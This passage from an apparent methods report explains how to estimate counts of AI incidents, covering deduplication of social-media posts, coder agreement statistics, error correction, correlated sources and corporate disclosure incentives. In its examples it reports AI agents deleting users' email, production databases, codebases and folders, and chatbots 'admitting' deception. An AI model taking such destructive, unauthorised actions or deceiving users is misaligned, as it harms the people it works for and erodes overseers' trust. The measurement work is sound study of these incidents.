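A widely reported incident will look like many incidents unless a database records reports and incidents separately, as the AI Incident Database does. Of the 895 posts on X that scored 5 or more, 112 described a single case in which an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, deleted a user's email. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for such duplicates in three stages.

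First they compared the wording of the posts' summaries. Their software gave more weight to words and pairs of words that were frequent in one summary and rare in the others. It then computed the cosine similarity of each pair of summaries, which is 0 if they share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. They grouped posts with an average similarity of at least 0.45, which reduced the 895 posts to 809 clusters.

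People can describe one event in very different words, so the second stage lowered the similarity threshold to 0.15. To merge, two clusters also had to name the same product and the same kind of action, such as "Claude" and deleting data, and their posts had to fall within 60 days of each other. This left 690 clusters. The rule has a weakness called chaining. If post A matches B, and B matches C, all three end up in one cluster even if A and C have little in common.

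In the third stage, the researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts. Chaining had put six separate deletions by Claude into one group, including the deletion of a mobile app's directory in December and a Downloads folder in March. The researchers split that group into six and another into five, and merged two groups about matplotlib, which brought the total to 698. They list Claude Opus 4.6 under "manual review" in their list of software, so the model that scored the posts apparently also helped check the grouping.

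Some of these decisions look doubtful. The group that they split into five events, about the coding service Replit, contains only two. By their own descriptions, two of the posts report the same deletion of a production database, two report the same erased codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several products' failures. They also treated a 67-day span as confirmation that the posts about Claude described different events, yet kept 11 posts about a deleted home directory together although these spanned 90 days. Late posts may be retellings, so a date limit works better on the date of the event than on the date of the post.

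Wrong merges could have hidden only a few incidents. Merging removed 197 posts, and 152 of these came from the nine large groups the researchers confirmed or created. Even if the other 45 were all removed by mistake, the true number would be 743, about 6% higher. There is no similar limit on the number of duplicates the method missed, and the Replit posts show that it missed some.

### Coding and agreement

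Coders need rules for borderline cases. Jiao and colleagues describe a school near Baltimore where an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun and police handcuffed the student. They coded the harm as a loss of rights and freedoms because the student had no physical injury. Under a rule that treats an armed response as physical danger, they would have put the same incident in another category.

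Agreement between coders who work separately shows whether the rules are clear. Simple percentages exaggerate it when most reports get the same code, because coders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read the same 100 reports. They agree that 10 are incidents and that 80 are not, and they split on the other 10, with each coder accepting five that the other rejects. They agree on 90% of the reports. Each accepts 15%, so by chance they would agree on 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5%, and κ is 0.61. κ is a fairer summary than the 90%, because the coders agreed on only half of the 20 reports that at least one of them accepted.

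Jiao and colleagues had two people code their incidents and compared the codes for a random sample of 150. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.73 for the kind of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it. By Krippendorff's convention, firm conclusions need an alpha above 0.80, and values from 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative ones. Counts by type of harm are therefore somewhat safer to use than counts by cause. Kappa was 0.58 for whether a severe outcome was plausible. The coders had the most trouble with contested boundaries, such as the one between improper and malicious use.

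For scores, a measure of agreement should count large differences more heavily than small ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Two human experts scored 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70. The researchers averaged each pair of scores into a consensus, after a discussion if the two differed by more than two points. They then had nine language models score the posts three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed best with the consensus, at 0.77.

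The model did about as well as one more expert. It scored 0.77 against the two experts' consensus, and a third expert of the same quality would have scored about 0.76 if the experts' errors were independent. The two experts agreed with each other less, at 0.70, but this doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a human. An average of two people's scores contains less random error than either score, so anyone will tend to agree better with the average.

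Even that coefficient is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 0.63 to 0.86 for 52 posts if it is treated as a correlation. The researchers also chose the posts to include an example of every behaviour they had identified and some posts that showed none. Agreement is easier on such a contrasting set than in the real stream, where fewer than one post in 200 scores 5 or more. They also picked the best of nine models using the same posts on which they reported its agreement, which favours a model that was lucky on those posts.

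Weighted kappa is also a poor measure of agreement on whether a post gets a 4 or a 5, the decision that determines the count, because a one-point difference barely lowers the coefficient. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cutoff of 6 would have left 182. Anyone who publishes such a count should give it at both cutoffs.

Opus 4.6 also had the highest self-consistency of the nine models, whose values ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, but consistent scores can still be biased. MIT describes a project in which a language-model pipeline from Arcola AI classified every incident in the AI Incident Database by cause, domain, risk level and severity. Using the same pipeline for every year makes the years easier to compare. But if the pipeline misclassifies a certain kind of case, and that kind becomes more common, the errors will look like a trend.

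### How many of the reports could be false?

When real cases are rare, a tiny error rate can produce a large share of the positives. By this reference's own arithmetic, if Opus 4.6 wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to 0.2% of the 183,420 screened posts on X, that would make about 367 false reports, or 41% of the 895. An error rate of 0.5% would make 917, more than the total. Merging duplicates increases the false share, because unrelated mistakes seldom resemble one another and mostly remain as separate "incidents". If all 367 remained, they would be 53% of the 698 left after merging.

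The test on 52 posts is too small to rule out either error rate. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant and the model had scored every one correctly, the upper 95% limit for its error rate would be about 3/52, or 5.8%. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% would take about 600 irrelevant posts with no errors, and ruling out 0.2% would take about 1,500.

The rise in the count is harder to attribute to false reports. At a constant error rate, false reports would have grown 1.7-fold, in step with the screened posts, but incidents grew 4.9-fold. At a rate of 0.2%, the first month would contain about 62 false reports and the last about 107. Subtracting these from the 65 and 319 incidents counted leaves 3 and 212, which makes the rise steeper. The first month also limits how high a constant rate could be, because a rate of 0.5% would have produced 156 false reports in a month with only 65 incidents. That is possible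 only if many of the false reports were similar enough to be merged.

This reply assumes that the error rate stayed constant, and it may not have. Several new tools for AI agents came out during those five months, and a long log of an agent's actions may be harder to judge than a short chat. A rise in the error rate from 0.21% to 0.60% could have produced the whole increase by itself. Cases as well documented as matplotlib make a rise that large unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the increase. Even with perfect coding, wider use of agents or a greater willingness to post could have raised the count without any model becoming more likely to scheme.

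### Correcting a count for coding errors

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It needs the coder's sensitivity (Se), the share of real cases that the coder accepts, and specificity (Sp), the share of other reports that the coder rejects. If a share *p* of the reports is real, the coder will accept the share

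q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The first term is the real cases that the coder catches, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the posts on X, *q* is 895/183,420, or 0.488%. Nobody has measured the model's sensitivity on a representative sample, so the table assumes 80%.

| Specificity | False-positive rate | Estimated number of real posts |
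|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 890 |
| 99.8% | 0.2% | 660 |
| 99.7% | 0.3% | 430 |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | below zero |

In the first row, the false alarms and missed cases almost cancel out, so the corrected figure is close to the original 895. A result below zero means that the assumed error rate is too high to fit the data, or that there are hardly any real cases. At a specificity of 99.8%, the sampling error is about 70 posts either way, while changing the specificity by a tenth of a percentage point moves the estimate by about 230, so an interval that includes only the sampling error would be far too narrow.

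Measuring specificity to a tenth of a percentage point requires checking thousands of posts, so checking only the positives takes less work. If experts examined a random 200 of the 698 incidents and confirmed 150, the estimate would be about 520 real incidents, with a 95% range of roughly 490 to 560. This method doesn't require knowing the specificity, provided the experts have enough evidence to judge.

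The estimator has to sample the rejected posts to find missed cases, because the check doesn't find them. Posts with a score of 4 are the most likely to include missed cases, so the estimator can sample them more heavily and weight the results to correct for this. The posts removed in the first screening are worth sampling too. There were 3.2 million of them, and if one in 10,000 described a real case, the screening lost about 320 reports.

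Surveys have the same problem with rare events. In the hypothetical survey about coding agents, 25 of 4,167 developers, or 0.6%, reported a deleted file. If 0.3% of the developers who lost nothing ticked "yes" by mistake, about half of the 25 cases are false and the estimated rate falls from 12 to 6 per million sessions. The researchers should ask the 25 what they lost. If all 25 can name the file, the estimate stays at 12 per million.

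### Several imperfect coders

Often nobody can confirm the true answer, and the estimator has only the judgments of several coders who disagree. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate the coders' error rates and the true answers together. In their example, several anaesthetists had graded the same patients' fitness for anaesthesia, and there was no outside standard to check the grades against.

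The model gives each coder a separate sensitivity and specificity. The calculation starts with a guess at which reports are real, usually the majority vote. It compares each coder's answers with that guess to estimate their error rates, then uses those rates to estimate the probability that each report is real, giving more weight to the more accurate coders. These probabilities replace the first guess, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

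Suppose that 10% of the reports are real and that the calculation has settled on these values:

| Coder | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 95% |
| Ben | 80% | 90% |
| Cleo | 60% | 70% |

Ana and Ben accept a report that Cleo rejects. The probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 if the report is real and 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.7 if it is not. Multiplying these by the shares of reports that are real (0.1) and not real (0.9) gives 0.0288 and 0.00315, so the probability that the report is real is 0.0288/(0.0288 + 0.00315), or 90%. If instead Ben and Cleo accept a report and Ana rejects it, the same calculation gives 16%, although a majority vote would accept both reports.

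Two coders are too few to fit this model. With yes-or-no answers, there are five unknowns (the share of real reports and two error rates per coder), but two coders' answers give only three independent frequencies. With three coders, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies, which is just enough. The coders must also be right more often than wrong, since otherwise the calculation can produce a solution in which every answer is reversed.

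The model's main assumption is that coders err independently, given whether a report is a real incident. Suppose there are 100,000 reports that are not real incidents, and each of three coders wrongly accepts 5% of them. If their errors are independent, all three will accept about 13 of the same reports. But if all three wrongly accept the same 2% and err independently on the remaining 3%, they will unanimously accept about 2,000, even though each coder's error rate is still 5%. Because the model can estimate accuracy only from agreement, it will treat these reports as near-certain incidents and overestimate the coders' accuracy.

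Errors of this sort are likely with posts about AI. In several cases that Shaffer Shane and colleagues list, an AI system "admitted" to deception after the user confronted it. Language models often agree with accusations, so the admission is weak evidence, but it may persuade both human and machine coders. A screenshot that omits the prompt can also mislead both. The researchers found that averaging the scores of two models never improved on Opus 4.6 alone. This could be because the second model was worse or because the models shared many of their mistakes.

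Adding a fourth or fifth coder of the same kind will not fix this. Whoever makes the estimate needs to check some of the reports against evidence that the coders did not see, such as the full session log, the state of the user's files or the company's own records. Checking even a few dozen reports, chosen at random from those on which all the coders agreed, would show whether their agreement is at all reliable.

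## Measuring how much error the reporters share

Reporters may agree because they are right or because the same thing misled them. Even after duplicate reports of an event are removed, reporters who separately estimate a total can still share sources, definitions or incentives, and therefore errors. The usual measure of shared error is the correlation *r* between two reporters' errors. It is 0 if one reporter's error doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two errors always rise and fall together.

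### The effective number of sources

Suppose that *n* reporters estimate the same quantity, that each one's error has variance s², and that every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors is *n* variances of s² plus *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*s². Dividing a sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², so the variance of the average report is

[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

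With independent errors it would be s²/*n*. The effective number of sources is the number of independent reports whose average would have the same variance as the average of the correlated ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Ten reports whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.6 carry as much information as 10/6.4, or 1.56, independent reports. As the number of reports grows, this effective number rises toward a limit of 1/*r*, or 1.67. Going from ten reports to a thousand therefore adds about a tenth of an independent report.

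The three analysts who estimated a country's incidents from English-language news had a shared bias of −40, while their individual biases and noise had a combined standard deviation of 10. If shared biases of that size are typical of such estimates, 1,600 of the variance of 1,700 is shared. The correlation between the analysts' errors is then 0.94, and the three together provide as much information as 1.04 independent analysts.

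*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) and *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) give the general theory, mainly for errors that follow a joint normal distribution. Clemen and Winkler call the resulting upper limits on precision "remarkably low". The variance formula above holds for errors with any distribution, but if they are normal, the estimator can turn the variance into a 95% range. The formula also assumes that the errors are centred on zero and that their correlation is known. An estimator who knows the direction and size of a shared bias should subtract it first, and use the correlation only for what remains uncertain. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) shows that when the dependence is harder to describe, the estimator can sometimes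 only put lower and upper limits on the effective number.

### Weights when some reports are more alike than others

Real reports seldom all have the same correlation. Two news outlets may use one agency while a third source has nothing to do with either. A covariance matrix Σ records this, with each report's error variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. If the estimator knows Σ, the weights that give the average its smallest possible variance are

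w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

where the bold-faced role of **1** is played by a column of ones. The weights add up to 1, and the variance of the weighted average is 1/(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1).

Suppose two outlets have errors correlated at 0.9, a third source is independent of both, and all three have variance 1. The average of the two outlets has a variance of (1 + 0.9)/2, or 0.95, which is barely better than the independent source alone. The best weights are about 0.26 for each outlet and 0.49 for the independent source, which give a variance of 0.49.

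Someone who assumed the three reports were independent would weight them equally and claim a variance of 0.33, but the true variance of that average is 0.53. Better weights would reduce it only to 0.49, so someone with time for only one correction should correct the stated uncertainty rather than the weights.

High correlations can also produce negative weights. Suppose one report has an error variance of 1, another has 4, and their errors are correlated at 0.8. The formula gives the better report a weight of 1.33 and the worse one −0.33. If they estimate 100 and 110 incidents, the combined estimate is 96.7, which is lower than both. This is reasonable if the variances and correlation are right. The shared error is larger in the worse report, so when that report is above the better one, the shared error has probably pushed both upward. With two reports, the worse one gets a negative weight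 whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.5 here.

But the estimator also has to estimate the correlation. With 20 past cases in which the truth later became known, an estimated correlation of 0.8 has a 95% range of about 0.55 to 0.92. Over that range, the worse report's weight falls from −0.04 to −0.63, and the combined estimate falls from 99.6 to 93.7. If the estimator used the weights for 0.92 and the true correlation was 0.55, the variance would be about 2, twice that of the better report alone. With so little data, it is safer to forbid negative weights, or to average the reports within each group of related sources and then combine the groups.

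### How closely experts agree

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), collect measurements from several fields. In one study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five facts, and the average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. By the formula, the 13 people at *Time* are equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters. If their average correlation were 0.9, they would be equivalent to 1.1.

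But these are correlations between the experts' estimates, and the formula needs the correlation between their errors. Two excellent forecasters who err independently will still give similar answers, because both follow the truth. If the true values vary across questions with variance V, and errors are unrelated to the truth, then

correlation between estimates = (V + rs²) / (V + s²)

When V is 1.5 times s², this comes to 0.60 even if *r* is zero. An analyst therefore can't use the published figures directly in the formula. To find *r*, the analyst needs past questions with known answers, and has to subtract the answer from each estimate before calculating the correlation.

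Some of the agreement seems to be shared error. Broomell and Budescu modelled judges who all see the same cues, such as test results or past sales. In the cases they worked through, the correlation between judges that remained after accounting for the truth was never negative and usually well above zero. Correlation among the cues generally affected the judges' agreement more than differences in how they weighed the cues did.

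They also tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts, who valued players from four or five statistics with the names removed. The average correlation between experts ranged from 0.61 in the group whose statistics overlapped least to 0.88 in the group whose statistics overlapped most. For AI incidents, this suggests that a second analyst with a different degree but the same news feed will add little. One who works from hospital records or insurance claims should add more, even if they are less skilled.

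### People count the same information twice

Readers often fail to allow for shared sources even when they know about them. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four equally reliable, independent computers produced estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw these four numbers. The other group saw the 12 and its average with each of the other three (10.5, 11 and 6). The second group resembles a reader who sees an agency report and three newspaper stories that each combine it with the newspaper's own reporting.

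Both groups had the same information, since anyone who knows the 12 can recover the other three numbers. The best estimate is the average of the four original numbers, 7.75. Averaging the second group's four messages gives 9.88, because it counts the 12 several times. People were scored on a scale where 0 means they allowed for the repetition correctly and 1 means they didn't allow for it at all. The median score was 0.68 in the second group and 0.05 in the first, according to the Enke and Zimmermann appendix. Most people scored close to 0 or 1.

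Higher pay hardly helped, with a median of 0.65. The median fell to zero when people had only two messages to combine. Most people also answered correctly when they saw both arrangements, which drew their attention to the difference. They could do the arithmetic but had not noticed they needed to. A diagram of the sources next to the reports is therefore likely to help more than a general warning about correlation.

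Such a warning could even worsen estimates from loosely related reports. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, gave people ten forecasts of a fictitious company's earnings and told them exactly how the forecasts' errors were correlated. People gave too much weight to forecasts with strongly or moderately correlated errors but too little to those with weakly correlated ones. Hossain and Okui attribute both results to an almost complete neglect of correlation combined with overprecision, the belief that information is more accurate than it is. As evidence that experts also neglect correlation, they quote the statistician Andrew Gelman, who admitted that he had ignored correlation between early-voting tallies when updating his forecast of the 2016 US presidential election.

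### Mapping who drew on whom

For most AI incidents, nobody will learn the true number, so the estimator can't measure the reports' errors directly. A map of sources is a good substitute when much of the dependence between reports comes from borrowed information, which *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses. The map should have an arrow from each source to every report that used it, with a rough indication of how heavily the report relied on that source.

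These shares imply a correlation. Suppose that two newspapers each give a weight *w* to the same agency's estimate and the rest to their own reporter's, and that the agency and both reporters have independent errors of equal variance. The correlation between the newspapers' errors is

r = w² / [w² + (1 − w)²]

If each outlet relies on the agency for half of its estimate, *r* is 0.5. If each relies on it for three quarters, *r* is 0.9, as for the two outlets in the weighting example. Outlets that only repeat the agency's estimate, as the press did with the Loss of Control Observatory's count for July 2026, have a correlation of 1 and together count as one source.

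Reports can share errors without citing each other, and a map of citations won't show these. Two analysts who never read each other's work may both overlook incidents reported only in Hindi, or both have reasons to keep their figures low. Whoever makes the estimate should therefore also note which reports share a definition, a language, a search method or a funder.

### Finding copies by their mistakes

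Reports often don't credit their sources. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) infers copying from the mistakes that sources share. Because a question has only one right answer but many wrong ones, independent sources often agree on the truth but rarely make the same mistake.

Their calculation compares two sources on details such as dates, places and product names. Suppose that the sources agree on *t* true details and *f* false ones, and differ on *d*. Then

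odds of copying = α/(1 − α) × [(1 − ε + cε)/(1 − ε)]^t × [(cm + ε − cε)/ε]^f × (1 − c)^d

Here α is the prior probability of copying, ε is the chance that a source working independently gets a detail wrong, *c* is the share of details that a copier copies, and *m* is the number of equally likely wrong answers for each detail. In a test on bookshops, Dong and colleagues set α and ε to 0.2, *c* to 0.8 and *m* to 100. With those values, a shared true detail multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, a shared false detail by about 400, and a detail on which the sources differ divides the odds by five.

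If two accounts of an AI incident agree on five details, all true, the probability of copying is 38%. If one of the five is false, the probability rises to 99.5%. If the accounts also differ on three other details, it falls to 62%.

A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying if many people would make it independently. With only two plausible wrong answers instead of 100, it would raise the odds of copying about eightfold, to a probability of 81%. For example, HuffPost Greece apparently dated the August 2025 visa applications to 2026. A second outlet could make the same mistake without copying, because a reader in October 2026 would naturally take "August" to mean August 2026.

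Using the formula requires knowing which details are true, which a vote can't establish until we know who copied. Dong and colleagues therefore guess who copied, count votes with a discount for likely copies, use the result to improve the guess, and repeat. If each of three sources has a 40% chance of depending on each of the others, together they count as about 2.1 votes.

In the bookshop test, Dong and colleagues used listings from 877 online shops to identify each book's authors, and checked the results for 100 books against their covers. The most common answer was right for 71% of those books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and also allowing for each shop's accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89%. Weighting shops by accuracy without looking for copying reached only 79%. A shop whose errors other shops have copied looks accurate because those shops agree with it.

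The method has three weaknesses for AI incidents. Accounts of a single incident may share only a few checkable details, whereas many pairs of bookshops had ten or more books in common. Deliberate deception can defeat the method. In a simulation with 25 honest sources, even 1,000 falsifiers who copied everything from one another could not get it to accept one false value, but six succeeded when they copied only half their data and filled in the rest at random. Finally, the method compares what sources state, so it cannot detect omissions that all sources share, such as incidents that every reporter overlooked.

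### Trying a range of correlations

When neither a map nor shared mistakes settle the correlation, the estimator can calculate the result for several plausible values. Shared error moves all the reports together, so the expected variance among them is only s²(1 − r). If the observed variance is D², the variance of the average is therefore about

D²[1 + (n − 1)r] / [n(1 − r)]

The three analysts who worked from English-language news reported 70, 52 and 61 incidents. Their average is 61, and D is 9.

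| Assumed correlation | Effective number of sources | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 51 to 71 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 10.4 | 41 to 81 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 18.7 | 24 to 98 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 27.5 | 7 to 115 |

The true number in that example was 100, and only the last range includes it. The ranges were also calculated as if the spread were known exactly. It was estimated from three reports, and allowing for that uncertainty would more than double the ranges' width.

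The analyst can't calculate which row is right from the three numbers alone. Choosing a row takes outside knowledge, in this case that all three reporters searched the same press. If a conclusion holds in every row that is plausible given the map of sources, the correlation doesn't matter for it. Otherwise the analyst should publish the rows and explain which assumption the conclusion depends on. The same applies to extremizing, which moves a pooled probability away from 50% on the assumption that the judges hold different evidence.

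Correlation can change the estimate as well as its range. The four reports of deleted files gave 2, 3, 12 and 20 cases per million sessions. Their equally weighted average on the log scale is 6.2. Suppose all four are equally uncertain, but Companies A and B learn of deletions only through customer complaints, so their errors are correlated at 0.9. The best weights become 0.17 for each company and 0.33 each for the survey and the audit, and the estimate rises to 8.2.

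### When unanimity lowers confidence

In the calculations so far, another report may add almost nothing, but it never makes the estimate worse if the weights are right. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a situation in which further agreement makes a claim less likely to be true.

Their main example is a police line-up. Based on experiments with eyewitnesses, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume a small chance that the police ran the line-up badly, for instance by choosing other participants who look nothing like the description. In a bad line-up, every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. Witnesses otherwise decide independently, and the probability of guilt before any of them speaks is 50%.

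If *q* is the chance of a bad line-up and all *n* witnesses pick the suspect, the odds of guilt are

[(1 − q) × 0.52^n + q × 0.9^n] / [(1 − q) × 0.133^n + q × 0.9^n]

The table gives the probability of guilt that follows from this formula.

| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | No bad line-ups | 1 in 10,000 bad | 1 in 100 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
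| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 58.5% |

If one line-up in 100 is bad, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks after three agreeing witnesses and never reaches 95%. If one in 10,000 is bad, it peaks after five. Ten witnesses are unlikely to all pick out even a guilty suspect, because each has only a 52% chance of doing so. Their agreement is much more likely if the line-up is bad, and identifications from a bad line-up leave guilt almost as uncertain as before.

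Some disagreement is therefore reassuring. If one line-up in 100 is bad and six of ten witnesses pick the suspect, the probability of guilt under the same model is 99.6%. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in the Talmud under which an ancient Jewish court freed a defendant if all its judges found him guilty. They concede that the model fits the court only roughly, because judges who confer are not independent.

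The result holds only if the faulty process produces agreement more often than the sound one. Suppose witnesses at a proper line-up recognised a guilty suspect 95% of the time instead of 52%. Unanimity would then be normal, and if one line-up in 100 were bad, the probability of guilt would rise from 98.9% after three witnesses to 99.4% after ten.

The faulty process must also yield no information about the truth. Gunn and colleagues consider a process that yields a little, such as a bad line-up where witnesses still pick guilty suspects slightly more often than innocent ones. Confidence falls at first, as it becomes clear that something went wrong, but rises again toward certainty with enough witnesses.

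Anyone combining reports of an AI incident has to estimate how often honest reports of that kind would agree. Server logs from ten separate companies should nearly always match on whether a model deleted a file, so it isn't suspicious when they all do. But ten users describing a long conversation from memory should differ about the order of events and the chatbot's words. If all ten give the same account in every detail, they may have read the same post.

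## Adjusting for the reporters' incentives

Reporters can make the same mistake without copying one another if they gain from the same answer. For example, two companies that lose customers when their products fail may both undercount the failures. An estimator can often tell whether a reporter's incentives favor overcounting or undercounting, but it is harder to tell how strongly.

### What reporters gain or lose

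The table gives the incentives one would expect from each reporter's position.

| Reporter | Reasons to report less | Reasons to report more |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Embarrassment about their own mistakes | Attention online, refunds, compensation |
| Journalists | Fear of libel suits | Publicity |
| Companies and their staff | Liability, reputation, the value of their shares | Credit for candour, or a grievance after leaving |
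| Evaluators | Access to future models, paid contracts | Publicity, funding from donors who worry about AI |
| Regulators | Blame for harms they failed to prevent | Larger budgets, new powers |

The evidence about reporters' incentives is best for companies. Liability discourages them from keeping a written record of harms, as McGregor pointed out. They also fear for their reputation. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, examined the AI risks that large US companies describe to investors and found that 42 companies consider errors by consumer-facing AI a threat to their reputation, and 24 think the same about mishandled personal data. In April 2025, the non-profit MITRE opened a site where companies can report attacks on their AI systems in confidence, according to Anti-Corruption Report. The offer of confidentiality suggests that companies are reluctant to report in public.

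Managers and employees who own company shares lose money when bad news lowers the price. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) cites earlier research in which managers disclosed bad news selectively or late. Companies also exaggerate. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) mentions recent enforcement and lawsuits over misleading claims about AI. A company may therefore overstate what its system can do and understate how often it fails.

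Publicity affects which incidents journalists cover. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, warn that incident databases depend on the press and therefore overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. In the sample that Chincholikar and Chawla studied, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of 307 incidents. These companies also have a great many users, so we can't tell from the counts how much of this concentration is due to press interest.

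For evaluators and regulators, even the direction of the bias is uncertain. A safety group that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to play down incidents, while one that depends on donations from people worried about AI has a reason to exaggerate them. Many groups are in both positions. The estimator has to look at each reporter's funder, contract or mandate, and should allow for bias in either direction if these don't show which is more likely.

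### AI incidents in company filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Chincholikar and Chawla used these filings to measure how often companies acknowledge incidents that others have documented. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after the incident.

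| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Mentions only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Warns in general terms about the technology or the harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The 95% range for the first row is 0.4% to 3.3%. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found no missed disclosures. The second row is less reliable, because a second coder put its three cases in three different categories. Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the kind of harm in the incident.

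The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly had financial or legal consequences. Zillow took charges of about $304 million to close a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its robotaxi company, Cruise. The companies disclosed none of the sample's 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content and none of its 57 errors by generative AI.

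Allmendinger and colleagues asked more broadly whether a company had ever warned investors about the type of risk involved. They combined three databases and found 1,901 incidents for which the company had made filings both before and after. Filings disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as false output and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The gap also exists within single companies, so differences in candor between companies can't fully explain it. Alphabet had warned in advance of the risk type for 66% of its system failures and Microsoft for 60%, but neither had done so for any of its social harms.

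In that study, companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. This is close to the 1.3% that Chincholikar and Chawla found, but it is not independent confirmation, since both studies use the AI Incident Database and many of the same filings.

A company that didn't disclose an incident may not have been concealing it. No general US rule required companies to report AI incidents in these years, and a misleading picture in Google's search results is probably too minor for Alphabet's investors to care about. A company may also have acknowledged an incident on its website or in a call with investors, which Chincholikar and Chawla did not search. In 22 of their 307 cases, the company had only hosted someone else's content or had no evident role. They say their result can't distinguish between such explanations. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but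 not what the incidents cost them, so their findings are equally consistent with companies hiding embarrassing events and with companies correctly applying a rule about money.

An estimator should therefore conclude almost nothing from the filings' failure to identify an incident. The
chance of that failure is 98.7% if the incident happened and about 100% if it didn't. Someone who thought the incident was 50% likely should lower that estimate to 49.7%.

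Scaling up the disclosed incidents works no better. The disclosure rate is between 0.4% and 3.3%, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 30 to 250, and the disclosed incidents are unusually expensive. Trends in disclosed incidents are also unreliable, because companies have changed what they disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the share of incidents whose risk type appeared in neither filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

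### What a second biased expert adds

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in *A model of expertise* (2001) that the benefit of consulting a second biased source depends on what that source wants. In their model, two experts who know the truth take turns advising a decision-maker who doesn't. Each expert wants a decision that differs from the truth in a known direction. Neither can prove what they say, and there is no penalty for lying.

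For example, suppose the true number of incidents is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A company wants an official's estimate to be 10 below the truth, and its dissatisfaction grows with the square of the estimate's distance from that preferred value. If the official believed the company's exact figures, the company would always report 10 too few incidents.

A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the company says only "below 70" or "above 70", and the official responds by estimating the midpoint, 35 or 85. If the true number is exactly 70, the company wants an estimate of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. It prefers 35 when the true number is below 70 and 85 when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. The official's typical error falls from 28.9 without advice to 17.6. With a bias of this size, the company cannot credibly divide the range more finely. Vincent Crawford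 and Joel Sobel had worked out this one-expert case in 1982.

The official could also consult the company's trade association, but it too wants a low estimate. Krishna and Morgan prove that the official gains nothing by consulting two experts biased in the same direction instead of only the less biased one.

A campaigner who wants an estimate 10 above the truth is far more useful, because they can deter the company from underreporting. The company reports first, and the campaigner can reply with a higher number, which the official accepts only if it is at least 20 above the company's. If the truth is 40 and the company says 40, the campaigner would like an estimate of 50 but gains nothing by claiming 60, which is as far from 50 as 40 is. If the truth is 50 and the company says 40, the campaigner claims 60 and the official accepts it. The company would have got a lower estimate, 50, by being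 honest, so it tells the truth.

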